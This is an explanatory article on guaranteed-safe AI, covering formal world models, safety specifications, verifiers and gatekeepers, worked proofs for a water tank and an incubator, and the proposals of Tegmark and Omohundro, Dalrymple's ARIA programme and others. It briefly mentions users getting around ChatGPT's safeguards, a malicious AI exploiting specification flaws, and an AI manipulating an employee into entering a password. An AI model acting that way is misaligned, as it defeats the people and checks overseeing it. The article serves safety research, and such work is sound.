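# Checking AI actions against a formal world model: guaranteed-safe AI and what its guarantees depend on

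## What does it mean to prove an AI's action safe?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of its safety. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes whether, or with what probability, an action meets the specification in the world model. Several researchers and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put the proposals forward in 2023 and 2024 for powerful AI, such as systems that might one day run a power grid. In their strictest form, the proposals allow the AI to take only actions that the verifier has approved.

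### Testing and proof

The method comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science much older than today's AI. Formal verification needs a mathematical description of a system and a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. A proof then shows that the system meets the specification in every case the description allows. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such a claim as P → [α]Q, meaning that if P holds at the start, then Q holds after all runs of α. Here α models a machine and its surroundings (such as a car on a road), P lists the assumptions, and Q is the safety condition.

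It is demanding to require that a claim hold for "all runs". Platzer's teaching example is a ball at a height H, with the claim that it never rises above H. As first written, the claim is false, because the formula has to hold for any values of its variables, including those where the ball is already moving upwards at the start. Platzer has to add the assumptions that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls downwards. Another assumption, made mainly to keep the algebra short, is that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. With these assumptions in P, the claim can be proved for every height and any number of bounces.

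The same approach finds faults in control software. *HyPLC* (2019) translated the control program of a water-treatment testbed into a model of this kind, added equations for the water, and tried to prove that the tank levels always stay between an upper and a lower threshold. The attempt showed that the program was unsafe. The researchers then changed the values at which the program switches to restrict the flow, and the proof succeeded.

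Testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as conditions on the road stay the same. But human drivers who get used to such cars may start to drive more aggressively around them, and then the estimate no longer applies. The paper's other example is ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months before release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

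Testing has an advantage over proof because a test runs on the actual car, on an actual road, while a proof is about a description of both. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a portfolio of methods that includes testing, and claim only that testing alone cannot support a high-assurance guarantee.

### Why check the action and leave the network alone?

Engineers write each line of an ordinary control program for a reason, and a proof can proceed line by line. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs looked right, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a proof could use.

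Researchers still try to verify networks, and since 2020 they have held a yearly competition for verification tools. Each problem pairs a network with a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. In a typical problem, a network that reads handwritten digits must give the same digit for every image that differs from a particular image by at most a small amount per pixel. The tool that came first in 2026 roughly works by taking the permitted range of every input and computing, layer by layer, bounds that are certain to contain each unit's output. If the final bounds exclude every wrong answer, the property holds. If they are too loose to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each one, and the number of pieces grows quickly when the network is large.

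*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the verification of neural networks as "an open problem". The largest network in its benchmarks, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), whereas large language models have many billions. Verification tools have particular trouble with transformers, the architecture behind language models. The benchmark proposers cut the competition's two transformer networks to two and three layers, which left roughly 70,000 parameters in each (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

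Faster tools might close some of this gap, but somebody would still have to write down the condition on the outputs. That is easy when the condition is "the same digit." It is harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether advice is harmful may depend on all sorts of facts about the world that don't appear in the network's inputs and outputs.

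So the proposals leave the network as it is and check its outputs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, the paper's co-author Nora Ammann describes a "verification gate" in which the AI proposes an action, and the action takes effect only if the verifier finds the chance of harm low enough. The guarantee then depends on the world model rather than on anyone understanding the AI, and proponents are betting that a world model is easier to make readable than a network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, but they concede that whether the comparison carries over to a given real domain is an empirical question.

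### Outputs and outcomes

Aircraft collision avoidance shows what a world model adds. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its original design needed more than two gigabytes of lookup tables, too much for older avionics, so researchers proposed replacing them with 45 small neural networks totaling about three megabytes. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), no one had proved that collisions could not happen, because the networks were so complex.

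Many properties of a neural network that gives aircraft collision-avoidance advisories can be checked using the network alone, because they concern only its inputs and outputs. One example is that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and straight ahead. Whether the two aircraft ever collide also depends on how fast they turn, what the other aircraft does, and which advisory the network gives a second later from the new positions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore concludes that verification must include the dynamics of the whole system to guarantee safety.

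Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observed that most verification work on these networks had dealt with the first sort of property, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. They analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together, in an approximate model that assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately, and an intruder that only flies straight. They found the system unsafe even under these favourable assumptions, so noisy sensors or an erratic intruder cannot explain the failure.

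Some useful specifications concern only the AI's output, and checking them doesn't require a world model. But most of what people mean by a dangerous AI concerns what happens after the output.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The world models in these proposals include uncertainty, because a model that predicted a single exact future would soon be wrong. The kind of uncertainty determines what a proof has to cover.

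Under Bayesian uncertainty, each possibility has a probability. If a technician finds an unlabelled pump and knows that the store held nine of the old type and one of the new, the chance that this is the new type is one in ten. A verifier can use that number to calculate a probability of failure.

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, nobody can give a single probability. For example, a new factory upstream may or may not draw on the river this summer, and it wasn't there in earlier summers, so there is no record to estimate a probability from. If the verifier used an invented probability, the final guarantee would depend on it, so the verifier has to show that the plan is safe whether or not the factory draws water.

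A nondeterministic model lists what may happen next without assigning probabilities. In Platzer's example, the car in front may brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and a proof about the car behind has to work for each case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model would include a set of behaviours that a person might show, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them, so the modeller would not have to predict which one a person will choose. However, fewer plans pass the check as the set of behaviours grows.

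A conservative over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (2011) models open-air water tanks that gain water from rain and lose it by evaporation. The model allows any rate of rain up to 1 unit per second and any rate of evaporation up to 0.5. A controller that is safe in the model is therefore safe in real weather, provided that real rain and evaporation stay within those limits. This caution also restricts the controller. The tanks may fill to 8, but the valves can change only once a second, and a second of the heaviest rain the model allows could add a whole unit, so the controller has to keep the levels at 7 or below.

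### A water tank

Keeping a tank from overflowing is a classic exercise in this field. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), for instance, a controller picks a new flow once in every time interval. Suppose an AI controls the outflow valve of such a tank, and the level is now 50 units. The safety specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 90 units for the next 24 hours. In the world model, the level rises by the inflow and falls by the outflow. The inflow can change at any moment to any value from 2 to 4 units an hour, and the model assigns no probabilities to these values. The AI proposes a constant outflow of 3 units an hour for 24 hours.

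The inflow minus the outflow is at least 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 4 − 3 = 1, so the level can drift by at most 1 unit an hour in either direction. Write L(t) for the level after t hours. Then

50 − t ≤ L(t) ≤ 50 + t,

and at the end of the 24 hours the level lies somewhere between 26 and 74. At every earlier moment the range is narrower. All of it falls between 10 and 90, and the verifier certifies the plan.

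If the AI had proposed an outflow of 1, the level could rise by up to 3 units an hour and pass 90 after 13 hours and 20 minutes. The verifier would reject that plan even though the level might well stay below 90, since it would end at 74 if the inflow stayed at 2 all day. By the same arithmetic, the verifier would accept any constant outflow from 2⅓ to 3⅔.

Simulating a thousand days would check only a thousand of the infinitely many possible inflow patterns. For this tank, two simulations would be enough, one with the inflow at 2 throughout and one with it at 4, because every other pattern gives a level between those two. But we need the inequality above to know that. In more complex systems, the worst case is usually harder to find.

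The result depends heavily on how the model represents uncertainty. Suppose the modeller replaced the bare range with probabilities, assuming that each hour's inflow is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4, independently of the other hours. High and low hours would then mostly cancel, and the level would end between 41 and 59 on more than 99 days in 100. This forecast is much tighter than 26 to 74, but it depends on the independence assumption. If a dry spell held the inflow at 2 for a whole day, the level would end at 26, which is within the wide range but next to impossible under the tight forecast.

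Over-approximation can also make the verifier reject a safe plan. If the true inflow never left the range from 2.3 to 3.6, an outflow of 3.8 would be safe, since the level could not fall below 14. But the verifier uses the wider range from 2 to 4, under which the level could fall to 6.8, so it rejects the plan.

The verifier has proved that if the level starts at 50, the outflow is exactly 3, and the inflow stays between 2 and 4, then the level stays between 26 and 74 for 24 hours. The AI is not part of the theorem, so the same proposal would have received the same certificate if it had been chosen at random. This is why the AI's inner workings can stay opaque.

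The physical tank does not appear in it either. The proof assumes that the gauge reads correctly, that the valve delivers 3 units when set to 3, that the tank has no leak, and that 10 and 90 are the right limits. If a storm pushes the inflow to 5, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the physical tank. Platzer points out that if you rename the file containing the verified model of a bouncing ball to "car", the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer. A proof can show that the controller works in the model, but whether the model fits the real system is a separate question. According to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), any model "necessarily deviates from the real system at least to some extent".

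## Who proposed this approach, and how do the proposals differ?

The idea of separating a model of the world from the program that acts on it is almost as old as AI research. Dalrymple and colleagues name the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate parts for modelling, specification and verification, and they do not claim that the architecture is new. Their 2024 paper gave a common name and definition to existing research agendas, which still differ on what the proof should cover and how strong it has to be.

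### The forerunners

Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had worked since at least 2016 on extending formal verification to systems with machine-learned parts, which he and his colleagues call verified AI. In 2022 they published fifteen principles for it. One is to specify safety for the whole system. Nobody knows how to write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but an engineer can write one that forbids the car from hitting anything. The verifier has to split the proof for the whole car into proofs about its parts, but the camera software still has no specification of its own. Seshia's group therefore proposed techniques that automatically infer what each part must deliver to the others.

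Christian Szegedy worked on how to generate the proofs. In 2020 he set out a path to autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate informal text into a formal language. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the scheme, one model translates the literature of mathematics and computer science into formal statements and another tries to prove them. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and both models train on the successes. The checker can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original text, so the scheme judges this indirectly, by whether the formal statement helps to prove other results in the way the informal one does.

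Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, wants AI that is provably beneficial to people. He helped develop one way to make this precise, a game in which a human and an AI share a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) but only the human knows it. The AI then does best by asking questions, watching the human and accepting correction. A proof that the AI benefits the human in this game depends on assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and many methods for learning preferences are very sensitive to those assumptions.

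In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argues against handing consequential tasks to a single opaque agent. He would organise the work so that planning, decision-making, execution and auditing are separate, and have planners write out their plans so that others can examine and reject them. He stresses that these are separate roles, and that one very capable model could fill them all. Dalrymple and colleagues do not list his proposal among their central examples of guaranteed-safe AI, but in the acknowledgements Dalrymple thanks Drexler for the separation between specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

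Dalrymple, who posts online as "davidad", had by then published his own proposal. He posted an early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, on 20 December 2022. The *Open Agency Architecture* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, credits the proposal to Dalrymple and Drexler, among others. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA had made the draft largely outdated. He dropped the name, though he still considers the later programme an open agency architecture.

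### Proofs for code, chips and laboratories

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the research group Beneficial AI Research, made the most sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (September 2023). They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to run only as software that carries a proof of its own safety.

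Proof-carrying code goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy some specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof first, so its owner need not trust whoever wrote the program. Necula originally applied the method to modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to extend it to far larger properties, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it has no influence over the checker. People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

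They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. In their account, networks are good at learning because a training procedure can improve them by small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such gradient to follow. After training, the network is only one of several ways to run what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what algorithms trained networks use, would extract the algorithm, and an AI would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They suggest testing this by training a network on lists sorted by a known program such as Quicksort and checking whether the interpretability tool can recover the sorting method from the network alone.

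They see no reason to expect the conversion to reduce performance. Their evidence is that older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions. This falls far short of showing that anyone could rewrite a language model as readable code.

Proofs about software are of little use if someone can run unproven software, so the plan also covers hardware. Provably compliant hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the hardware's specification. Provable contracts, modeled on the "smart contracts" that release payments on a blockchain, are rules that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. The rules for amending these contracts, for instance by a vote, would also be contracts.

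The proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would need a proof that its design is safe for people. The data centre would reject uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. These requirements would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

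### Is it the only path?

The paper's subtitle calls this approach "the only path to controllable AGI", and the paper makes a weaker and a stronger version of that claim. The abstract calls it the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, which is close to true by definition, since a guarantee against every possible attack needs something like a proof. The paper later calls it likely the only way to avoid existential risk, which also requires that approaches without a guarantee will probably fail. Many bridges stand without a proof that they cannot fall, so the stronger claim depends on how AGI differs from a bridge.

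Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, since a proof could in principle go through every state. But a computer with a gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 states, so a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find.

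The inference is weaker for the physical world. A "model" in Gödel's theorem is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms, so a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, which may be impossible in the physical system. The water tank's verifier, for example, had to reject an outflow of 3.8 even if the true inflow made it safe. The authors acknowledge part of this gap. They hold that a computation can approximate any physical system, but they list bounding the errors as an unsolved challenge.

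They then argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find the flaw, and will exploit it if it is malicious or serves a malicious person. It is easy to accept that there will be malicious people. The paper cites a language model from Meta whose weights leaked within a week, and a hacker who gave another open model the goal of destroying humanity. The claim about finding flaws needs more defence. Reading an encrypted message without the key is not strictly impossible, because anyone could guess the key, but if the key is long enough, no computer could get through the guesses. Some flaws may be out of reach in the same way. A proof could allow for this by bounding the probability of a violation, and they do ask for proofs of that kind. They would then have to weaken their recurring claim that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible to a claim about what is provably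 unlikely.

The authors insist on an explicit proof, even though a system might be safe without one. They argue that a clever adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, and that only a mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy. This holds for the steps of the proof, but its premises about the physical world still come from measurements, which an adversary might falsify. The authors therefore also want sensors whose readings come with proofs of validity. Nobody had built the full set of such devices when they wrote.

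The specification is a weak point too. The paper sets aside requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and starts with easier ones, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. That specification would still be met if an AI persuaded an employee to type in the password. The paper acknowledges that people can be manipulated, citing persuasion, bribery and blackmail as reasons not to leave nuclear launches to small groups of humans.

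The plan also needs nearly everyone to take part, because a single supplier of powerful chips without the checks would let people get around it. The paper proposes a global industry standard, which it compares to drug approval except that the hardware would enforce it. It concedes that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its own government.

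*Provably safe systems* argues that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, and that passing tests for known risks is necessary but not sufficient. Both points are fair. They show that these methods give no guarantee, but they don't establish how likely the methods are to fail. Eight months later, Tegmark and Omohundro both signed the 2024 paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues write that guaranteed-safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. The alternative they describe is to extract a readable policy from a network and prove properties of it directly, without a separate world model. This is very close to the distillation step in *Provably safe systems*.

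### ARIA's wager

ARIA's programme started from a similar worry but relied on a different incentive. It grew out of *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024), whose reading list includes the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. ARIA published the programme thesis in February 2024 and later revised it. The revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a planned "gatekeeper" that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed limits.

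The deployed system could remain a neural network. Other AI models would help people write an auditable mathematical model of its surroundings, search for proofs, and train the network into a form that is easier to verify. The target was also weaker than a proof that harm is impossible. One example specification requires a less than one in ten thousand chance that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

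Dalrymple organised the work around three objections that he expected to hear:

- Sceptics would say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so one team would build a tool with which experts on, say, power grids or epidemics could write such specifications without being mathematicians.
- They would say that verified AI could never compete economically. A second team would train a controller with proven bounds and show, in simulation, that it outperforms uncertified ones.
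- And if they said that no one would use it, a third group would get an organisation to run such a system in actual production.

The programme was to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple hoped that success would change how governments and companies see the race to build AI. He models their choice as a game in which each player decides whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems can protect humanity against rogue AIs. Cooperation becomes a stable outcome of the game if that period lasts under 15 years and the verified systems earn over 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn during it.

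In Dalrymple's diagram, which a later revision of the thesis explains in words, players currently believe that the safe route would take 30 years and yield 3%, so cooperating isn't worth it to them. After a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6%, while the reality would be 10 years and 20%. The game would then be a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is stable if each expects the other to join in, but so is hunting hares. Even on Dalrymple's own assumptions, therefore, the programme could make agreement possible without bringing it about. The expected figures are close to his limits, and modestly worse ones would undo the result. He also needs the players to believe that the same method can defend humanity against hostile AI, and a verified grid controller would be only indirect evidence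 of that.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that regulators require hardware makers to check proofs. Dalrymple was betting that the players in AI development would choose verified AI once they had seen that it worked and was profitable.

### A common definition

In November 2023 the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Mila institute in Quebec, write that they "obtained common knowledge of their AI safety agendas' similarities" there, and they call this a key cause of the joint paper. The paper appeared in May 2024 with seventeen authors, including Seshia, Szegedy and Omohundro. Bengio's own proposal has an AI weigh many possible world models by how well they fit the data.

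To count as guaranteed-safe under the definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, a system must meet three criteria, one for each component:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally as determined by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. It may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable.
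3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and over-approximates them conservatively where that is feasible.

The criterion for the world model is the most demanding, because the verifier cannot check it. The water tank model, which does not include leaks, would fail this criterion if the real tank could leak.

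The criterion on the verifier is looser, because it accepts an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that an estimate approaches the right answer as computing time grows. An operator with a deadline doesn't know how far off the estimate still is. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and says strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where one knows how much remains unchecked after a finite time. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without having a strong guarantee. ARIA's later revision of its thesis widened the plan from sound upper bounds on the probability of failure (level 9) to levels 7 to 9, so that estimates with only asymptotic guarantees could qualify if an adversarial search for the worst case accompanied them.

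World models also have a scale, from 0 (no model) to 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world). The physics-based models that Tegmark and Omohundro want belong at level 4, which requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. ARIA aimed for levels 2 to 4, which also include machine-learned models that people have tested or audited.

This definition is so broad that the paper's examples range from translating programs between two languages, with a proof that both versions do the same thing, to a "climate agent" that would design interventions to stabilise the climate. The paper also gives a political reason for certificates that is close to Dalrymple's wager. Rivals who distrust each other can each check a certificate, much as the parties to nuclear treaties check that none of them is diverting material to weapons. This assumes that the rivals have already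 agreed on the specification and the world model.

| Proposal | What it verifies | Against what model | Guarantee it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues, verified AI | A whole system with learned parts, through proofs about the parts | Simplified models of the parts and contracts between them | Formal proof of safety for the whole system |
| Szegedy, autoformalisation | Formal versions of mathematical statements and programs | The axioms of a formal language | Machine-checked proof |
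| Russell, provably beneficial AI | How an AI behaves towards a person | A game in which only the person knows the shared goal | Proof that the AI benefits the person |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | An AI's code, the hardware that runs it, and physical actions | Models of hardware and attackers, built up from physics | Proof that a violation is impossible, or a bound on its probability |
| Dalrymple, Safeguarded AI | A trained controller in its surroundings | Models of one domain that people have audited | Upper bound on the probability of harm; later also asymptotic estimates |
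| Bengio, cautious scientist AI | Proposed actions | Many possible models, weighted by the data | Bounds that converge as computation grows |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, guaranteed-safe AI | An AI system or its outputs | One or more models of all relevant effects | Any quantitative guarantee, from an asymptotic one to a full proof |

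## How is a proposed action checked, step by step?

All of these proposals need a way to check what an AI would do against a model of the world and a statement of what is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues formalize this check in an appendix, using four mathematical objects.

### The formal definition

Suppose an AI controls the heater of a laboratory incubator that should stay at 37°C. The definition starts from a set A of actions (the heater settings), a set S of world states (the true temperatures) and a set O of observations (the thermometer readings). The four objects are:

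- **Policy**, π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). The star means a sequence of any length, and Δ(A) means all the ways of spreading probability over the actions. So the policy takes every past reading and setting, plus the newest reading, and returns a probability for each possible next setting.
- **World model**, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Given the current state and an action, the model returns a set (the P) of probability distributions over the next reading and the next state. If the set has one member, all the uncertainty is Bayesian. If nobody can say which of several distributions is right, the set contains all of them, and that is how the definition represents Knightian uncertainty.
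- **Safety specification**, ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The specification gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. For the incubator, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability, over all the distributions that m allows, that the temperature strays 5 degrees from its target within 24 hours.
- **Verifier**, V: Π × M → P([0, 1]). This is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers, such as "between 0 and 0.0001", because the exact value is often out of reach.

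The four components together form a guaranteed-safe AI system if the verifier's answer falls within a range that someone has set as permissible. The definition also allows a verifier that never finishes but keeps producing better estimates, in which case its set of possible values should shrink over time. The printed condition has the set growing instead, which is presumably an error, since the same sentence requires increasing accuracy.

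The verifier takes a policy as input, so to check a single action it also needs the rule the AI will follow afterwards. For example, an hour at full power may leave the cultures unharmed if the heater is then turned down, but kill them if it stays up. The formal definition also sets no requirement for how well the model m matches the real incubator. That requirement appears only in the version in words, whose third criterion is that the model must cover all relevant effects.

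### From a modelling language to a running system

Somebody has to write down m and ψ before any check can start. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA, which describes the gatekeeper workflow, begins with the language for doing so. Engineers already have many such languages, including differential equations for heat and probabilistic models for disease, but models in different languages are hard to combine. Some problems need such combinations. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, so a model of an epidemic has to connect to a model of a power grid. Dalrymple proposes a more general language in which experts can define their own kinds of model and combine them, with both sorts of uncertainty. The thesis doesn't list the kinds of things the world contains, because Dalrymple accepts the AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that such lists never end.

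Next, to write the model and the specification, developers would fine-tune several copies of a frontier AI model, each for a different job. One discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and proposes changes to the specification. Another questions scientists about the domain, and others extract equations from papers or fit them to data. All their proposals go into a version-control system as patches, the way programmers submit changes to shared software, and people review every patch. The thesis limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability but lets the AI that searches for solutions be strongly superhuman. This makes sense because people must be able to judge the assistants' work, whereas a proof checker can verify the solutions.

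A third set of models then trains the controller and looks for a proof that it meets the specification. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation can be added to the training data. The search can also change the controller's structure, for example by removing parts of the network, to make a proof easier to find.

The proof has to establish that

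for every C in I, the expected share of unsafe trajectories is at most p%.

C is one set of starting conditions in the place where the system will run, and I is an infinite family of such conditions that people consider plausible. If the proof checker accepts the certificate, the system goes into use. If not, the AI gets a counterexample or an error message and tries again. The thesis also lists, as a stretch goal, compiling the network into software that demonstrably computes the same function the checker approved. Without this step, a programming error in the deployed version could mean that the proof no longer applies to it.

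The original diagram ends at deployment and includes no expiry date. In his revised thesis, Dalrymple asks for "finite-horizon" guarantees, which cover only a stated period, and for a backup policy in case verification fails. He also allows either a verifier that checks the whole policy once, in advance, or a faster one that checks each action just before the system takes it. Checking in advance avoids the risk that the verifier runs out of time during operation, but it has to cover every situation the system might meet, and the number of these can grow exponentially. Checking each action only has to cover what might follow from the current state.

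### How strong must the verifier be?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the kind of assurance they give:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Tests built from templates with random variation, plus automated evaluations |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's responses |
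| 5 | The same search, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | The same coverage in the limit, with the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper bound that the true probability of failure in the model cannot exceed, including proofs that it is zero |
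| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places strong guarantees at level 8 and above on its scale of verifiers. Levels 1 to 5 can find failures but can also miss them, and levels 6 and 7 are certain to give the right answer only if the verifier runs for ever.

Suppose the world model for the incubator is a single probability distribution, and the verifier simulates 30,000 independent days without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, it can then stop and report with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the model is below 3/30,000, or one in ten thousand. If the model contains a set of distributions, the simulation has to use the worst one, and random sampling doesn't reveal which one that is. Such nondeterministic models therefore usually need either a proof or a search for the worst case.

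The paper acknowledges that strong guarantees are expensive even for fairly simple properties of software, because the work takes rare expertise. It suggests giving most of that work to an AI that has learned only from mathematics and computer science and can act only by adding theorems to a library. Such a system would know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it. That isolation is easy to maintain for pure mathematics but harder when the theorems concern a power grid, because the AI then has to work with a detailed model of the grid.

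### A certificate in full

A proof about the incubator has to cover every sequence of hourly disturbances, but a barrier function reduces this to checking a single hour.

Write x for the number of degrees by which the incubator is off target. The AI proposes a policy that removes half of any deviation within an hour, while opened doors and draughts add a disturbance w. In the world model, then,

x(next hour) = x/2 + w,

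with w anywhere between −1 and 1. The incubator starts within 1 degree of its target, and a deviation of 5 degrees or more is unsafe. A barrier function B gives every state a number and has three properties:

1. B is zero or less in every permitted starting state.
2. B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it will be zero or less an hour later, whatever the disturbance.

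If such a function exists, the system can never become unsafe, because B starts at or below zero, the third property keeps it there each hour, and B is above zero in every unsafe state.

For the incubator, B(x) = x² − 4 works. A starting deviation of at most 1 gives at most 1 − 4 = −3. An unsafe deviation gives at least 25 − 4 = 21. If B is zero or less, x is between −2 and 2, so the next deviation is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 in either direction and B is again zero or less. The deviation therefore stays within 2 degrees at every hourly reading for as long as the model holds, and proving this requires no simulation.

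One might expect the safety limit itself to do as the barrier, and for this incubator it would. In general it doesn't. A car that is 30 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but if its brakes take off at most 5 metres per second each second, it needs 40 metres to stop. A barrier function for the car has to include its speed v as well as its distance d:

B = v²/10 − d,

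which is the stopping distance minus the distance left. Under full braking, the first term falls at a rate of v while the second part, −d, rises at the same rate, so B stays constant. A gatekeeper can let the AI drive as it likes while B is below zero and insist on full braking when B reaches zero. Finding the right function takes insight (here, that the stopping distance is what counts), but once somebody has found it, the check takes a few lines.

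### When disturbances have no upper limit

Real disturbances rarely have a firm limit like 1 degree. Suppose instead that w can be any size, but that it averages zero whatever has happened before and has a standard deviation of half a degree, so w² averages 1/4. No barrier function can now rule out a breach, because a huge disturbance is always possible, but the probability of a breach still has an upper bound.

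The proof needs a quantity that, on average, never increases. Mathematicians call this a supermartingale: given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value is at most its present value. Consider x² first. Its expected value after an hour is x²/4 + 1/4, because the cross term x·w averages zero. This can be larger than x², for example when x = 0, but never by more than 1/4. So let t be the number of hours since the start and add an allowance that shrinks by 1/4 each hour:

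M(t) = x² + (24 − t)/4.

The expected value of x² rises by at most 1/4 while the allowance falls by 1/4, so M is a supermartingale. M is also never negative during the 24 hours.

If the incubator starts exactly on target, M begins at 24/4 = 6. Now stop the clock at the first breach, or after 24 hours if there is none. The average of M at that moment is still at most 6. In every run with a breach, x² is at least 25, so M is at least 25. If breaches happened with probability q, the average of M would be at least 25q, and therefore

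q ≤ 6/25 = 24%.

The bound is 24% even though the deviation is usually well under a degree. The model gives only the average and standard deviation of the disturbance, so the bound has to hold for every disturbance that fits them. For example, the disturbance could be exactly zero in 99 hours out of 100 and 5 degrees up or down in the remaining hour. The incubator would then breach its limit on about 21 days in 100, so 24% is close to the best possible bound.

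A stronger assumption about the disturbance gives a much stronger bound. If each hour's disturbance follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, e^(x²) can replace x². Its expected value after an hour is √2·e^(x²/2), which never exceeds e^(x²) + 1/2, so the allowance has to fall by 1/2 each hour. M now starts at 1 + 12 = 13 and is at least e²⁵, or about 72 billion, at a breach, so the probability of a breach is below 2 in 10 billion. Under a limit of one in ten thousand, the gatekeeper would reject the policy with the first world model and accept it with the second. Only the assumption about draughts differs between the two cases.

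The calculation also gives a reason to limit the time in use. The first bound grows by one percentage point per hour, so after 100 hours it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. To continue, an operator needs a new certificate that starts from the temperature at that time.

### Why the checker can be small

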